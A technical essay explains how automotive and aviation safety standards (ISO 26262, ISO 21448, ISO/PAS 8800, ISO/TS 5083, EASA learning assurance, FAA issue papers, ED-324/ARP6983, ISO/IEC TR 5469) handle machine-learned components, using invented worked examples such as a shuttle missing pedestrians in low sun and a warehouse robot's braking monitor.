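ISO 26262 starts from a description of what the vehicle should do and addresses failures to do it. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of potholes. If the description doesn't require the car to slow down on bad surfaces, driving too fast over a pothole is not a malfunction, and nobody following the standard will write a safety requirement about it.

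The standard also calls for developers to fix every error they find. This works for programming mistakes, but BMW's engineers consider it unsuitable for perception. They give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. No current system meets this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always turn up more violations. ISO 26262 can account for a remaining failure rate in hardware that wears out, but not in a detector that works as built and is sometimes wrong.

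With a driver at the wheel, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the risk fairly neatly. BMW's example is a lane-keeping system. No driver could correct a violent swerve, so this hazard gets the highest safety integrity level, ASIL D, and engineers add a simple steering limiter, which they can build and verify under ISO 26262. A driver can usually correct a gentle drift out of the lane. ISO 21448 applies to this hazard, and the developers might accept one such drift in 1,000 hours and confirm that rate in road tests.

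Without a driver to correct a gentle drift, the same components have to meet strict requirements on both faults and performance. BMW therefore merged the "functional safety" and "SOTIF" processes for its level 3 system and stopped using those terms.

### Harm without a failure

Under ISO 21448, an accident without a fault begins with a functional insufficiency, which is a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. The insufficiency causes harm only if a triggering condition in the surroundings turns it into hazardous behaviour, someone is in a position to be hurt, and nobody prevents the harm in time.

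*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both kinds of insufficiency with an automated car following a lorry that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car doesn't increase its distance because it cannot see the ice properly, which is a performance insufficiency. When the ice slides off, the car swerves and endangers a vehicle in the next lane. Every component has worked as designed, but the designers specified the manoeuvre badly, which is an insufficiency of specification.

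ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) also covers foreseeable misuse by the user, but it excludes deliberate abuse and systems, such as airbags, that have well-established tests.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for the shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses under an overcast sky, and the shuttle stops | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses with low sun behind them, and testers have seen the network miss such people |
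| **Unknown** | Area 4: a visitor crosses carrying a Christmas tree, which nobody considered, and the shuttle stops anyway | Area 3: a porter crosses behind a tall laundry cage, which nobody considered, and the network doesn't detect them |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Developers shrink area 2 by improving the design until a scenario is no longer hazardous, or by restricting the ODD so that the scenario no longer arises. Nobody can measure area 3 directly, but it shrinks when somebody discovers a scenario in it. That scenario then belongs to area 2 until developers address it. A good search for unknown scenarios can therefore lengthen the list of known hazards, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that the team is doing worse.

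*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process. The developers specify the system, identify its hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They then search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If they find the design cannot be safe enough, they change it and start again. Otherwise they plan the tests, evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for example through long-term fleet testing. They then argue for release, and once the vehicles are on the road, they monitor whether the estimate of remaining risk was right.

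### The rate of harm as a product

ISO 21448 has no ASILs. Developers ask only whether a hazard could cause any harm and whether people can generally control it. Unless the hazard is harmless or controllable, they must set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which the system would be unreasonably dangerous. Putze and colleagues see this coarse sorting as arguably a step backwards from ISO 26262 and criticise the standard for not explaining it.

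The developers also have to justify the criterion, for example by arguing that the system is at least as safe as a comparable one already in use, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which can brake for no reason and cause a collision from behind. It must not cause such collisions more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate that developers can work out from traffic statistics. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this criterion is strict in one respect, since most needless braking harms nobody, and lenient in another, since such systems cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

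Developers can break the rate of harm down into factors. With T for the triggering condition, B for the hazardous behaviour, U for the failure to control it and H for the harm:

rate of H = rate of T × P(B given T) × P(U given T and B) × P(H given T, B and U)

The standard's annexes also include a factor for whether anyone is exposed to the hazard. For the shuttle, it is simpler to include this factor in T by counting only occasions when a pedestrian is in its path. All the numbers below are invented.

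| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in the shuttle's path with low sun behind them | 2 times in 100 operating hours |
| The network doesn't detect them in time | 1 in 100 |
| Neither the short-range sensor nor the pedestrian prevents a collision | 1 in 20 |
| The collision causes a serious injury | 1 in 10 |
| Serious injuries from this cause: 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in a million hours |

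Suppose the acceptance criterion allows only 10⁻⁷ per hour for this cause. If the other factors stay the same, the network may miss at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.001, or one person in 1,000. The developers could instead leave the network unchanged and take the shuttle out of service at the times of day when nine in ten of these encounters happen. They could also make the shuttle slow down in glare, which would make collisions rarer and less severe.

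Putze and colleagues find three faults in the calculation in the standard's annex. The annex makes some probabilities conditional only on the previous step, when they should depend on all the earlier steps, as in the formula above. It also follows a single path to harm, although there are usually several, and their rates need to be added. In their example, the ice can injure the car's passengers because the car was following too closely or because its swerve went wrong. The annex also treats some factors as known from field data, when they may depend on the system itself. If the shuttle's route planner sends it west along the main drive every evening instead of east, the first factor rises even though the network hasn't changed.

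The limit of one in 1,000 differs clearly from the failure-rate targets in ISO 26262, which apply to random hardware failures, because a missed pedestrian is a systematic failure. The limit holds only for a particular place and pattern of use, like the earlier miss rates for the shopping street and the hospital. It also lets developers knowingly release a system with unfixed errors if the errors are rare enough.

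ISO 21448 allows this kind of target but does not require it. Putze and colleagues found that its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy never require anyone to quantify the risk, although most of its examples of acceptance criteria are quantitative. They also found that it has few firm requirements compared with ISO 26262 or UL 4600. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow ISO 21448, one using a figure like the shuttle's and the other using only a reasoned judgement that low sun is manageable. This matters more than for a purely voluntary standard, because a UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448.

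### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 applies when a safety requirement is assigned to a component that uses AI. The other standards cover hazard analysis, which is done at vehicle level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. It therefore focuses on helping developers build an assurance argument for their own project. It mainly covers machine learning, but not the details of any one method.

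ISO/PAS 8800 can apply where ISO 21448 does not. One example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, since controlling an engine does not require understanding traffic. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines another, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough there because the system had no complex sensors.

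*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the requirements. The table combines them with the topics in ISO's contents list. The examples are again for the shuttle.

| Subject | What the developers have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | Define the inputs the AI must handle, and trace each requirement to a vehicle-level requirement or to a possible cause of error | "Miss at most one person in 1,000 in low sun" |
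| Data life cycle | Plan how to collect, check and maintain the data; analyse how gaps in them could violate a safety requirement | Count the images with a person in front of the sun, by season and height of the sun |
| Architecture | Justify the choice of AI technology and add measures against its remaining errors | Add a sensor that glare doesn't affect |
| Verification and validation | Test the component alone and inside the larger system, with a pass mark for every test | Repeat the low-sun tests with the real camera behind the real windscreen |
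| Assurance argument | Argue from the evidence that the AI is safe enough, and evaluate that argument | Explain why 3,000 low-sun encounters are sufficient |
| Operation | Collect field data, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and approve the model again after retraining | Review every late braking on sunny evenings |

Much of this resembles AMLAS. Hawkins, who helped develop AMLAS, uses the same stop-sign detector as an example, with the same three data sets and the same four properties of good data. A team that has followed AMLAS could therefore probably reuse most of its evidence, although Hawkins's example doesn't address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800.

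ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to older standards at several points. They must follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and ordinary programming mistakes, such as a bug in the code that runs the network. They also use methods from the software part of ISO 26262 to choose test cases for the AI, such as testing at the boundaries of the permitted inputs. For errors that occur without a fault, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of ISO 21448 with a model of what causes insufficiencies in AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that insufficiencies found in operation should also feed into the requirements.

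One of the most useful obligations is that developers must tell the team responsible for the larger system if the AI doesn't meet a requirement, or meets it for only some of its inputs. Suppose the shuttle's network still misses one person in 200 in low sun after several rounds of retraining. The AI team has to report this even if the network's average over all weather is good, and the vehicle team then has to reduce one of the other factors in the product.

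### The whole driving system

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the driving system from the first definition of the feature to its operation on the road. It describes a safety case for the whole system, supported by risk acceptance criteria, design, verification and validation. It also covers subjects outside the vehicle, such as user training, instructions for emergency crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

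*ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, explains why another document was needed. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were both first written with human-driven vehicles in mind, although ISO 21448 now includes automation levels 3 and 4. The industry also had no state-of-the-art engineering standard for automated driving. However, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, so it does not cover many of the vehicles now on the road.

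### One pedestrian in low sun

The shuttle approaches the outpatient crossing at 20 km/h with the sun just above the road. Glare washes out the middle of the camera image, so the network detects a pedestrian at 6 m instead of the required 10.5 m. The shuttle hits them at about 15 km/h.

| Document | Where the developers should have caught it | What they should have found |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety analysis of the camera and its electronics | Nothing, if the camera worked as specified; a stuck exposure control, if that was what whitened the image |
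| ISO 21448 | Analysis of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Low sun behind a pedestrian makes the network detect people late |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data requirements and the record of known insufficiencies | The data include too few people in glare, or the network fails its requirement for them |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety case for the driving system, including its ODD | The shuttle keeps its speed when it can no longer see far enough |

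If nothing was broken, the main omission is in the ISO 21448 analysis. Low sun is a well-known problem for cameras, so the developers should have treated it as a known scenario. The AI team had a separate chance to notice it. Hawkins's stop-sign detector, for instance, has to reach its required score at several angles of glare, and a similar requirement for pedestrians would probably have exposed the weakness. At the system level, the developers could have made the accident much less likely without improving the network, by slowing the shuttle to 10 km/h so that it could stop much sooner. One example solution in ISO/TS 5083 is a design that adapts driving decisions to what the system can currently do.

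Four chances to catch the same problem are better than one only if each team knows what the others have assumed. BMW's engineers complain that the standards overlap, which duplicates work, yet can still leave gaps in responsibility. At the hospital, the AI team might not address glare because it expects the operator to suspend the service on bright evenings, while the operator runs the shuttle because nobody has mentioned a problem. Both teams could still have complete documentation. The duty to report known insufficiencies helps only if the AI team has tested the network in glare and found the insufficiency.

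### From a vehicle target to a network's score

BMW's engineers raise a more technical objection, that nobody can reliably trace an acceptance criterion for a vehicle down to a metric for a model. For level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the criterion down to individual components but gives only vague guidance on how, and ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the assumption that this has already been done. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study with 19 participants at five companies, reports similar difficulties among practitioners, including breaking requirements down, tracing them and quantifying quality.

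Recent research hasn't closed the gap. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets limits on sensor noise for an AI driving model and maps them to ISO 21448. A single limit was too strict for four of six scenarios, so the paper sets a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a budget for severe errors, but leaves open how to derive that budget from a level of risk society would accept.

BMW's approach is to build the system from redundant parts, measure how often each part fails and use simulation to calculate the risk of the whole system. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated chances of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and the chance that at least two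 sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy spray hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar in one encounter in 10,000. The true chance of a miss would then be about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters would include such spray. BMW presents independence as an initial assumption and analyses dependence in a separate step, where most of the difficulty now lies.

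Other papers address the reasoning that connects the two levels. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for the part of the safety case that links the system's safety requirements to the performance of its perception components. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests setting an upper bound on the chance of hazardous behaviour under given conditions, much like the shuttle's one in 1,000. This makes the target concrete enough for a perception team to test.

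The acceptable risk still has to be converted into a performance requirement for the model. Hawkins requires the model to detect stop signs in 95% of frames but never states how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, so a reader can't check whether the requirement follows from that rate.

The conversion is hard for the shuttle because misses in successive pictures may not be independent. Suppose its camera takes ten pictures of a pedestrian before the shuttle has to brake, and one detection is enough. If misses were independent, a network that missed the pedestrian in half of all pictures would miss them in all ten only once in 1,024 encounters, so even this very poor network would meet the target. In low sun, though, the glare that hides somebody in one picture will probably hide them in the next, so the developers would have to count whole encounters in low sun instead of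 relying on a score for single pictures.

The standards do leave the hardest step to their users, as the objection says, but that step is not impossible. Developers can trace a target down to the chance of failing to detect a person under stated conditions, and they can test that directly. This approach is weakest where nobody has identified a path to harm, or where failures assumed to be independent turn out to be connected.

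### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all four documents. The comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary for the third edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the new edition to adapt the software part to machine learning and to appear in 2027. That date looks optimistic because Part 1 was still a working draft in 2026.

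The second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at a similar stage. ISO began a study of its working draft on 3 July 2026. The draft's scope still excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so the division between the two standards seems likely to remain. ISO registered a revision of ISO/TS 5083 on 1 December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

ISO/PAS 8800 will change the most. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full international standard. ISO now plans a series of full standards under the number 8800. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts can add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. The German standards institute DIN also lists two supporting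 reports, both begun on 2 June 2026: *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

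## How do aviation authorities plan to certify learned functions?

Carmakers often choose which of these standards to follow, but an aircraft manufacturer needs an authority's approval. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, even an aircraft that already has a standard airworthiness certificate needs a new certification before it can incorporate AI. The FAA and EASA agree that existing guidance doesn't fully cover learned functions. EASA wrote general guidance first and is now turning it into rules, while the FAA works through individual projects under its existing rules. Both are also helping to draft a common standard, ED-324/ARP6983, but they disagree about what it should examine.

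### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Under the full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, the learned component must also meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have sufficient generalisation (how well it performs on inputs it was not trained on) and robustness (how well it copes with noise and adverse conditions).

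Learning assurance adds a second V, for the network, to the conventional one, and together they form a W. For a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, engineers first turn the system's requirements into requirements for the network and its data, such as which kinds of runway and what visibility the images must cover. They then collect the images, train the network and verify it on images not used in training, which produces a fixed set of weights. In the conventional V, programmers and hardware engineers build those weights into the aircraft's computer using the usual standards, and the team tests the installed network and then the whole system.

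In EASA's W-shaped process, the model is trained on the ground, and the aircraft carries a frozen copy that only calculates outputs. This lets EASA concentrate on the frozen copy and rely as little as possible on the training tools, which few companies could qualify to aviation standards. If the company later changes the aircraft's processor, it has to analyse which evidence it must produce again.

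The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, sets numbered objectives for this work. The table lists the main objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, with invented examples for the runway camera.

| Objective | What the developers must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data and check the data against them | Confirm that the images include wet runways and that the labels mark the edges correctly |
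| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Measure the position error at airports that were not in the training data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it | Record the versions of the training software |
| LM-04 | Put a number on how well the model generalises | Limit the error rate to expect on new approaches |
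| LM-06 | Show that converting the model for the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour | Repeat the tests after rounding the weights to fit a smaller processor |

LM-04 is probably the hardest. A simple statistical bound shows why. Suppose developers compare K candidate networks on n independent images. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate of whichever network they choose exceeds its measured error rate by no more than:

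√(ln(K/δ) ÷ 2n)

For one finished network, 10,000 test images and δ = 1%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of at most 3.5%. The developers cannot get a similar result from their training images, because K would then have to count every network that training could have produced. With a million weights of 8 bits each, the margin would be more than 1,600 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. More refined measures of complexity can reduce this margin, and EASA has sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods. The bound from test images holds only if they are a fair, independent sample of what the camera will see in service, and frames from a single landing are not independent.

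The assurance argument therefore depends heavily on the operational design domain. Engineers can check whether the aircraft was in conditions that the developers had declared and tested, even though they can't trace a network's output to a written rule. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticizes EASA for making these domains central without giving developers further guidance on defining them. The criticism seems fair, since a poorly defined domain undermines both the data requirements and the error bound.

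EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who use them. A pilot needs to know promptly when the runway position is unreliable, whereas engineers and accident investigators need technical detail and recorded data. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### AI levels and the limit on criticality

EASA classifies systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The sub-levels below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the latest concept paper. The examples are again invented.

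| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts camera images after the flight |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends abandoning the approach |
| 2A | Acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Steers along the approach that the pilot selected |
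| 2B | Works with the person on a shared goal | Revises the approach together with the pilot when the wind changes |
| 3A | Has full authority, but a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Lands a cargo drone under remote supervision |
| 3B | Has full authority with no human involved | Lands the drone with nobody supervising |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which is A for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. A display that only outlines the runway is AI Level 1A, but it could still need assurance level B if pilots depended on it in fog.

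EASA's initial policy was to accept only offline supervised learning, and no learned component that included items at level A or B. EASA also refused to lower the level merely because the network was a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attributed the limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques, and expected EASA to revisit it as techniques improved.

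It is unclear whether the limit still stands in that form. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Neither the announcement nor the September conference paper mentions lifting the limit on levels A and B.

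According to mefby, the proposal would allow an assurance level one step lower for a system shown to make flying safer overall, except where failure would be most catastrophic. If EASA adopts this, some level B functions might drop to level C and avoid the old limit. That would be a concession, because certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do when it fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents.

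The concept papers are not binding. Until formal rules exist, EASA also works case by case, applying the papers' objectives to individual projects through special conditions and documents called certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal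 had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. Level 3 therefore has draft guidance but no proposed rule.

### The FAA's project-by-project route

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for many learned systems. They require a designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that its failures pose no unacceptable hazard, but they don't specify how to build it. But the FAA lacks an accepted way to show compliance, because learned functions can't be traced from requirements to code in the usual way.

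The FAA fills this gap with issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on how a particular project will show compliance. It prefers to begin with functions whose failure has minor effects and with aircraft that put fewer people at risk. For example, it says level D may be appropriate for a small drone's system even if that system could cause a loss of control. Once several projects have produced similar answers, the FAA plans to turn them into general guidance.

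The roadmap distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems. A learned system does not change while in service. Its developers can train an improved version on recorded flights, but they have to assure each version before installation. A learning system keeps changing in flight, so its developers cannot qualify every version and would have to assure the learning mechanism itself. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain a research topic for more than three years.

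The FAA is also wary of EASA's language. EASA calls Level 2B "human-AI teaming", whereas the FAA insists in its roadmap that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The FAA worries that treating software as a colleague blurs the designer's responsibility and leads pilots to expect it to fail as a person would. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what pilots learn in training.

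General guidance has been slow to arrive. The roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft memo on machine learning for the end of 2024, and papers on specific uses for early 2026, but gave no date for the advisory circulars that would follow. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject.

### The cruise-altitude adviser

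The best-documented American project is a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, the same job done by the conventional algorithm it replaced. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, Kyle Ford of Collins says the aim was to test the certification path itself, which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

Collins deliberately chose a level D function. The network only gives advice, and a pilot decides whether to follow it. This let both sides concentrate on the new kinds of evidence with little risk to a flight if they made a mistake.

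The company began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and operating conditions. The paper then explained where the training data came from, how the engineers had selected them, and which tools and settings they had used to train the network. The last part reported tests showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't give the test results or the network's size.

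The FAA and Collins then agreed, in an approved issue paper, on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. An issue paper settles the method of showing compliance but does not by itself approve a product. As in EASA's policy, being a small part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet.

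Collins showed that an authority will accept a neural network under existing rules, but its case was about the easiest available. The network's answers could be checked against an old algorithm, and level D has light tracing requirements. A camera system at level C would have no such algorithm to check against and would face stricter tracing requirements.

### The joint draft standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to serve both authorities, as DO-178C does for conventional software. Its main new unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway camera, it would include the code that resizes each image and the code that converts the network's output into a position. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one.

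The constituent marks where conventional engineering hands over to the new process. System engineers assess the hazards in the usual way and assign requirements to the constituent. Its developers then go through a life cycle of five main processes:

- They write the constituent's detailed requirements and design its architecture.
- They collect and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
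- They build, train and optimise the model.
- They validate the requirements, checking that these are correct and complete.
- They verify the data and the trained model against the requirements.

Software and hardware engineers then implement the constituent under DO-178C and DO-254, which remain unchanged. Checking that the implemented model still matches the trained version doesn't fit within either standard, because a model may be split between several programs or processors and its developers can confirm the match only after integration.

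SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to an FAA meeting, limits the standard's first issue to supervised learning that stops before deployment. The first issue goes no higher than level C for aircraft, with equivalent limits for air traffic systems. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, developers cannot use the standard at all. It also excludes information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes the authorities, could not yet agree on guidance for levels A and B. So even if EASA has relaxed its own limit, a company with a level B network would have no agreed standard to follow.

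Publication was originally planned for 2022 and has been delayed repeatedly. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and by that August the target was June 2026. The group's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, along with use cases and other supporting material. EASA has published its draft guidance on reinforcement learning a year before the group expects to finish its analysis of the gaps.

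The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking. EASA also insists that the standard continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, and that it reflect practice across the industry.

### Examining the process or the model

The FAA's objection is more fundamental. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers make a model and too little on the model they deploy. In line with this view, the FAA's own roadmap proposes a separate industry standard for validating algorithms as "black boxes", judged by their inputs and outputs. The FAA has told industry that it expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and provide evidence for each. The examples are invented and involve a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

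| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Difference from the old algorithm's altitude on the recorded cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating domain and outside it | The altitude it recommends for an aircraft heavier than any in the data |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Average difference on new flights |
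| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Probability that a recommendation is within 1,000 ft of the right one |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Effect of a 1 °C error in the air temperature |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Coverage of extreme weights and winds |

There is a good argument for the FAA's position. Learned components lack the track record that justifies trusting a careful process for hand-written code, so a complete set of development records is weaker evidence than it looks. But engineers can easily examine a frozen network by running it millions of times, and they can sometimes prove properties of it. In an analysis described by Cofer (2023), the verification tool Marabou confirmed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously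 close intruder flying in the same direction. The analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which an audit of the training records could easily have missed.

In August 2025, the working group told the FAA why it favours a process-based approach. The draft requires a hazard assessment first, excludes the most critical functions and the least understood kinds of learning, and requires controls on each step in proportion to the risk. The group also argued that its approach is performance-based, because the system's requirements set the targets for the model and its data. In its view, this limits development errors and unintended behaviour.

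A stronger reason for examining the process is that measurements of a model depend on how they were made. If the company tested 500 candidate networks on the same 10,000 images and submitted the best, the margin in the earlier formula would rise from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points. An assessor could discover this only from the development records, because the submitted network and its score would look the same as if the company had tested only one. Missing data are a worse problem. If the company photographed only dry runways, the measured error would be low, and the FAA's requirement for data completeness would expose the gap only if somebody had listed wet runways among the conditions to cover. Making that list is part of the development process.

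Despite the dispute, the two positions overlap, since EASA's objectives include measured performance and generalisation, and the FAA's list includes the data. The weight each kind of evidence deserves probably depends on the function. Direct measurement can settle most questions about the cruise-altitude adviser, but an assessor has more reason to examine how people chose and labelled the images for the runway camera.

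The FAA is also exploring a framework called Overarching Properties, which could accommodate both. A developer argues that the specified behaviour is what the users need (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness) and that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A report for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues applies the framework to a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway, using structured arguments to identify ways the system could fail.

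Manufacturers mostly want to certify a learned function only once. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that certifying everything twice could make learned functions uneconomic, and the American industry association AIA asks regulators to recognise one another's findings and focus on the safety goals. Both have a commercial interest in avoiding duplicate certification, but it is not clear that the extra paperwork would improve safety.

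To narrow the disagreement, several teams could build the same runway detector with different degrees of process control, and an independent group could test the detectors at airports none of the teams had used. If detectors with equally good measurements differed in quality, and the better ones came from the better-controlled projects, that would favour the working group's approach. If the measurements alone predicted the results, the FAA would have the better case. Records of problems in service would also help, provided investigators noted whether a development audit or a test of the finished model could have caught each one. However, a level D function that only gives advice will produce few such records, and level C functions, where the answer matters more, are on hold until the standard is ready.

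## Can a conventional safety function guard a learned one?

The draft aviation standard stops at level C because its working group could not agree on how to assure more critical networks. Functional safety engineers have long handled this kind of problem by leaving the complicated component untrusted and adding a simpler function, built to the usual standards, that intervenes before the component can do harm. The saw guard cuts the power when the door opens, so nobody has to assure the operator's judgement.

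The cross-industry guide to functional safety with AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it offers explanation and advice but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### A monitor for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries materials around a warehouse at 1.5 m/s. A learned planner, the complex controller in this design, chooses its route and speed. The makers cannot show that the planner always keeps clear of people, so they add a runtime monitor, a switch and a fallback (here, the brakes). The parts work together as follows:

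1. The planner sends a speed and direction to the switch ten times a second.
2. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead by timing reflected light, which involves no learning.
3. The monitor compares that distance with a limit.
4. If the distance is above the limit, the switch passes the planner's command to the motors. Otherwise it disconnects the planner and applies the brakes.
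5. Once the path has been clear for a few seconds, the switch gives control back to the planner.

The monitor must act while the robot can still stop in time. If a person is walking towards the robot, the limit has to be at least:

S = (v + w)t + v²/2a + wv/a + m

Here v is the robot's speed, w is the person's speed, t is the time from measurement to braking, a is the deceleration, and m is a margin for measurement error. The table uses the invented values w = 1.6 m/s, t = 0.3 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and m = 0.2 m.

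| Robot's speed | Robot travels before braking | Robot travels while braking | Person walks meanwhile | Limit, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.08 m | 1.01 m | 1.4 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 2.08 m | 3.5 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 3.00 m | 3.68 m | 7.8 m |

At 1.5 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 cm to the limit, and a wet floor that halved the braking would raise it to 5.8 m. Engineers can measure all these quantities and build the scanner, monitor, switch and brakes to the required integrity level in the usual way. For this hazard, an assessor doesn't have to understand how the planner works.

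The monitor can also restrict the planner without disconnecting it, which is sometimes called a safety cage. For example, it could cut the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s when somebody comes within 4.1 m and stop it only if they come within 1.4 m. The larger distance leaves the robot room to slow down first. Control theory offers more general methods, such as barrier functions, which work out the states in which the system can still stay safe and keep it within them. TR 5469 warns against simple limits that restrict the learned component too much. The robot would then behave much like its limiter, and the makers would gain nothing from the planner.

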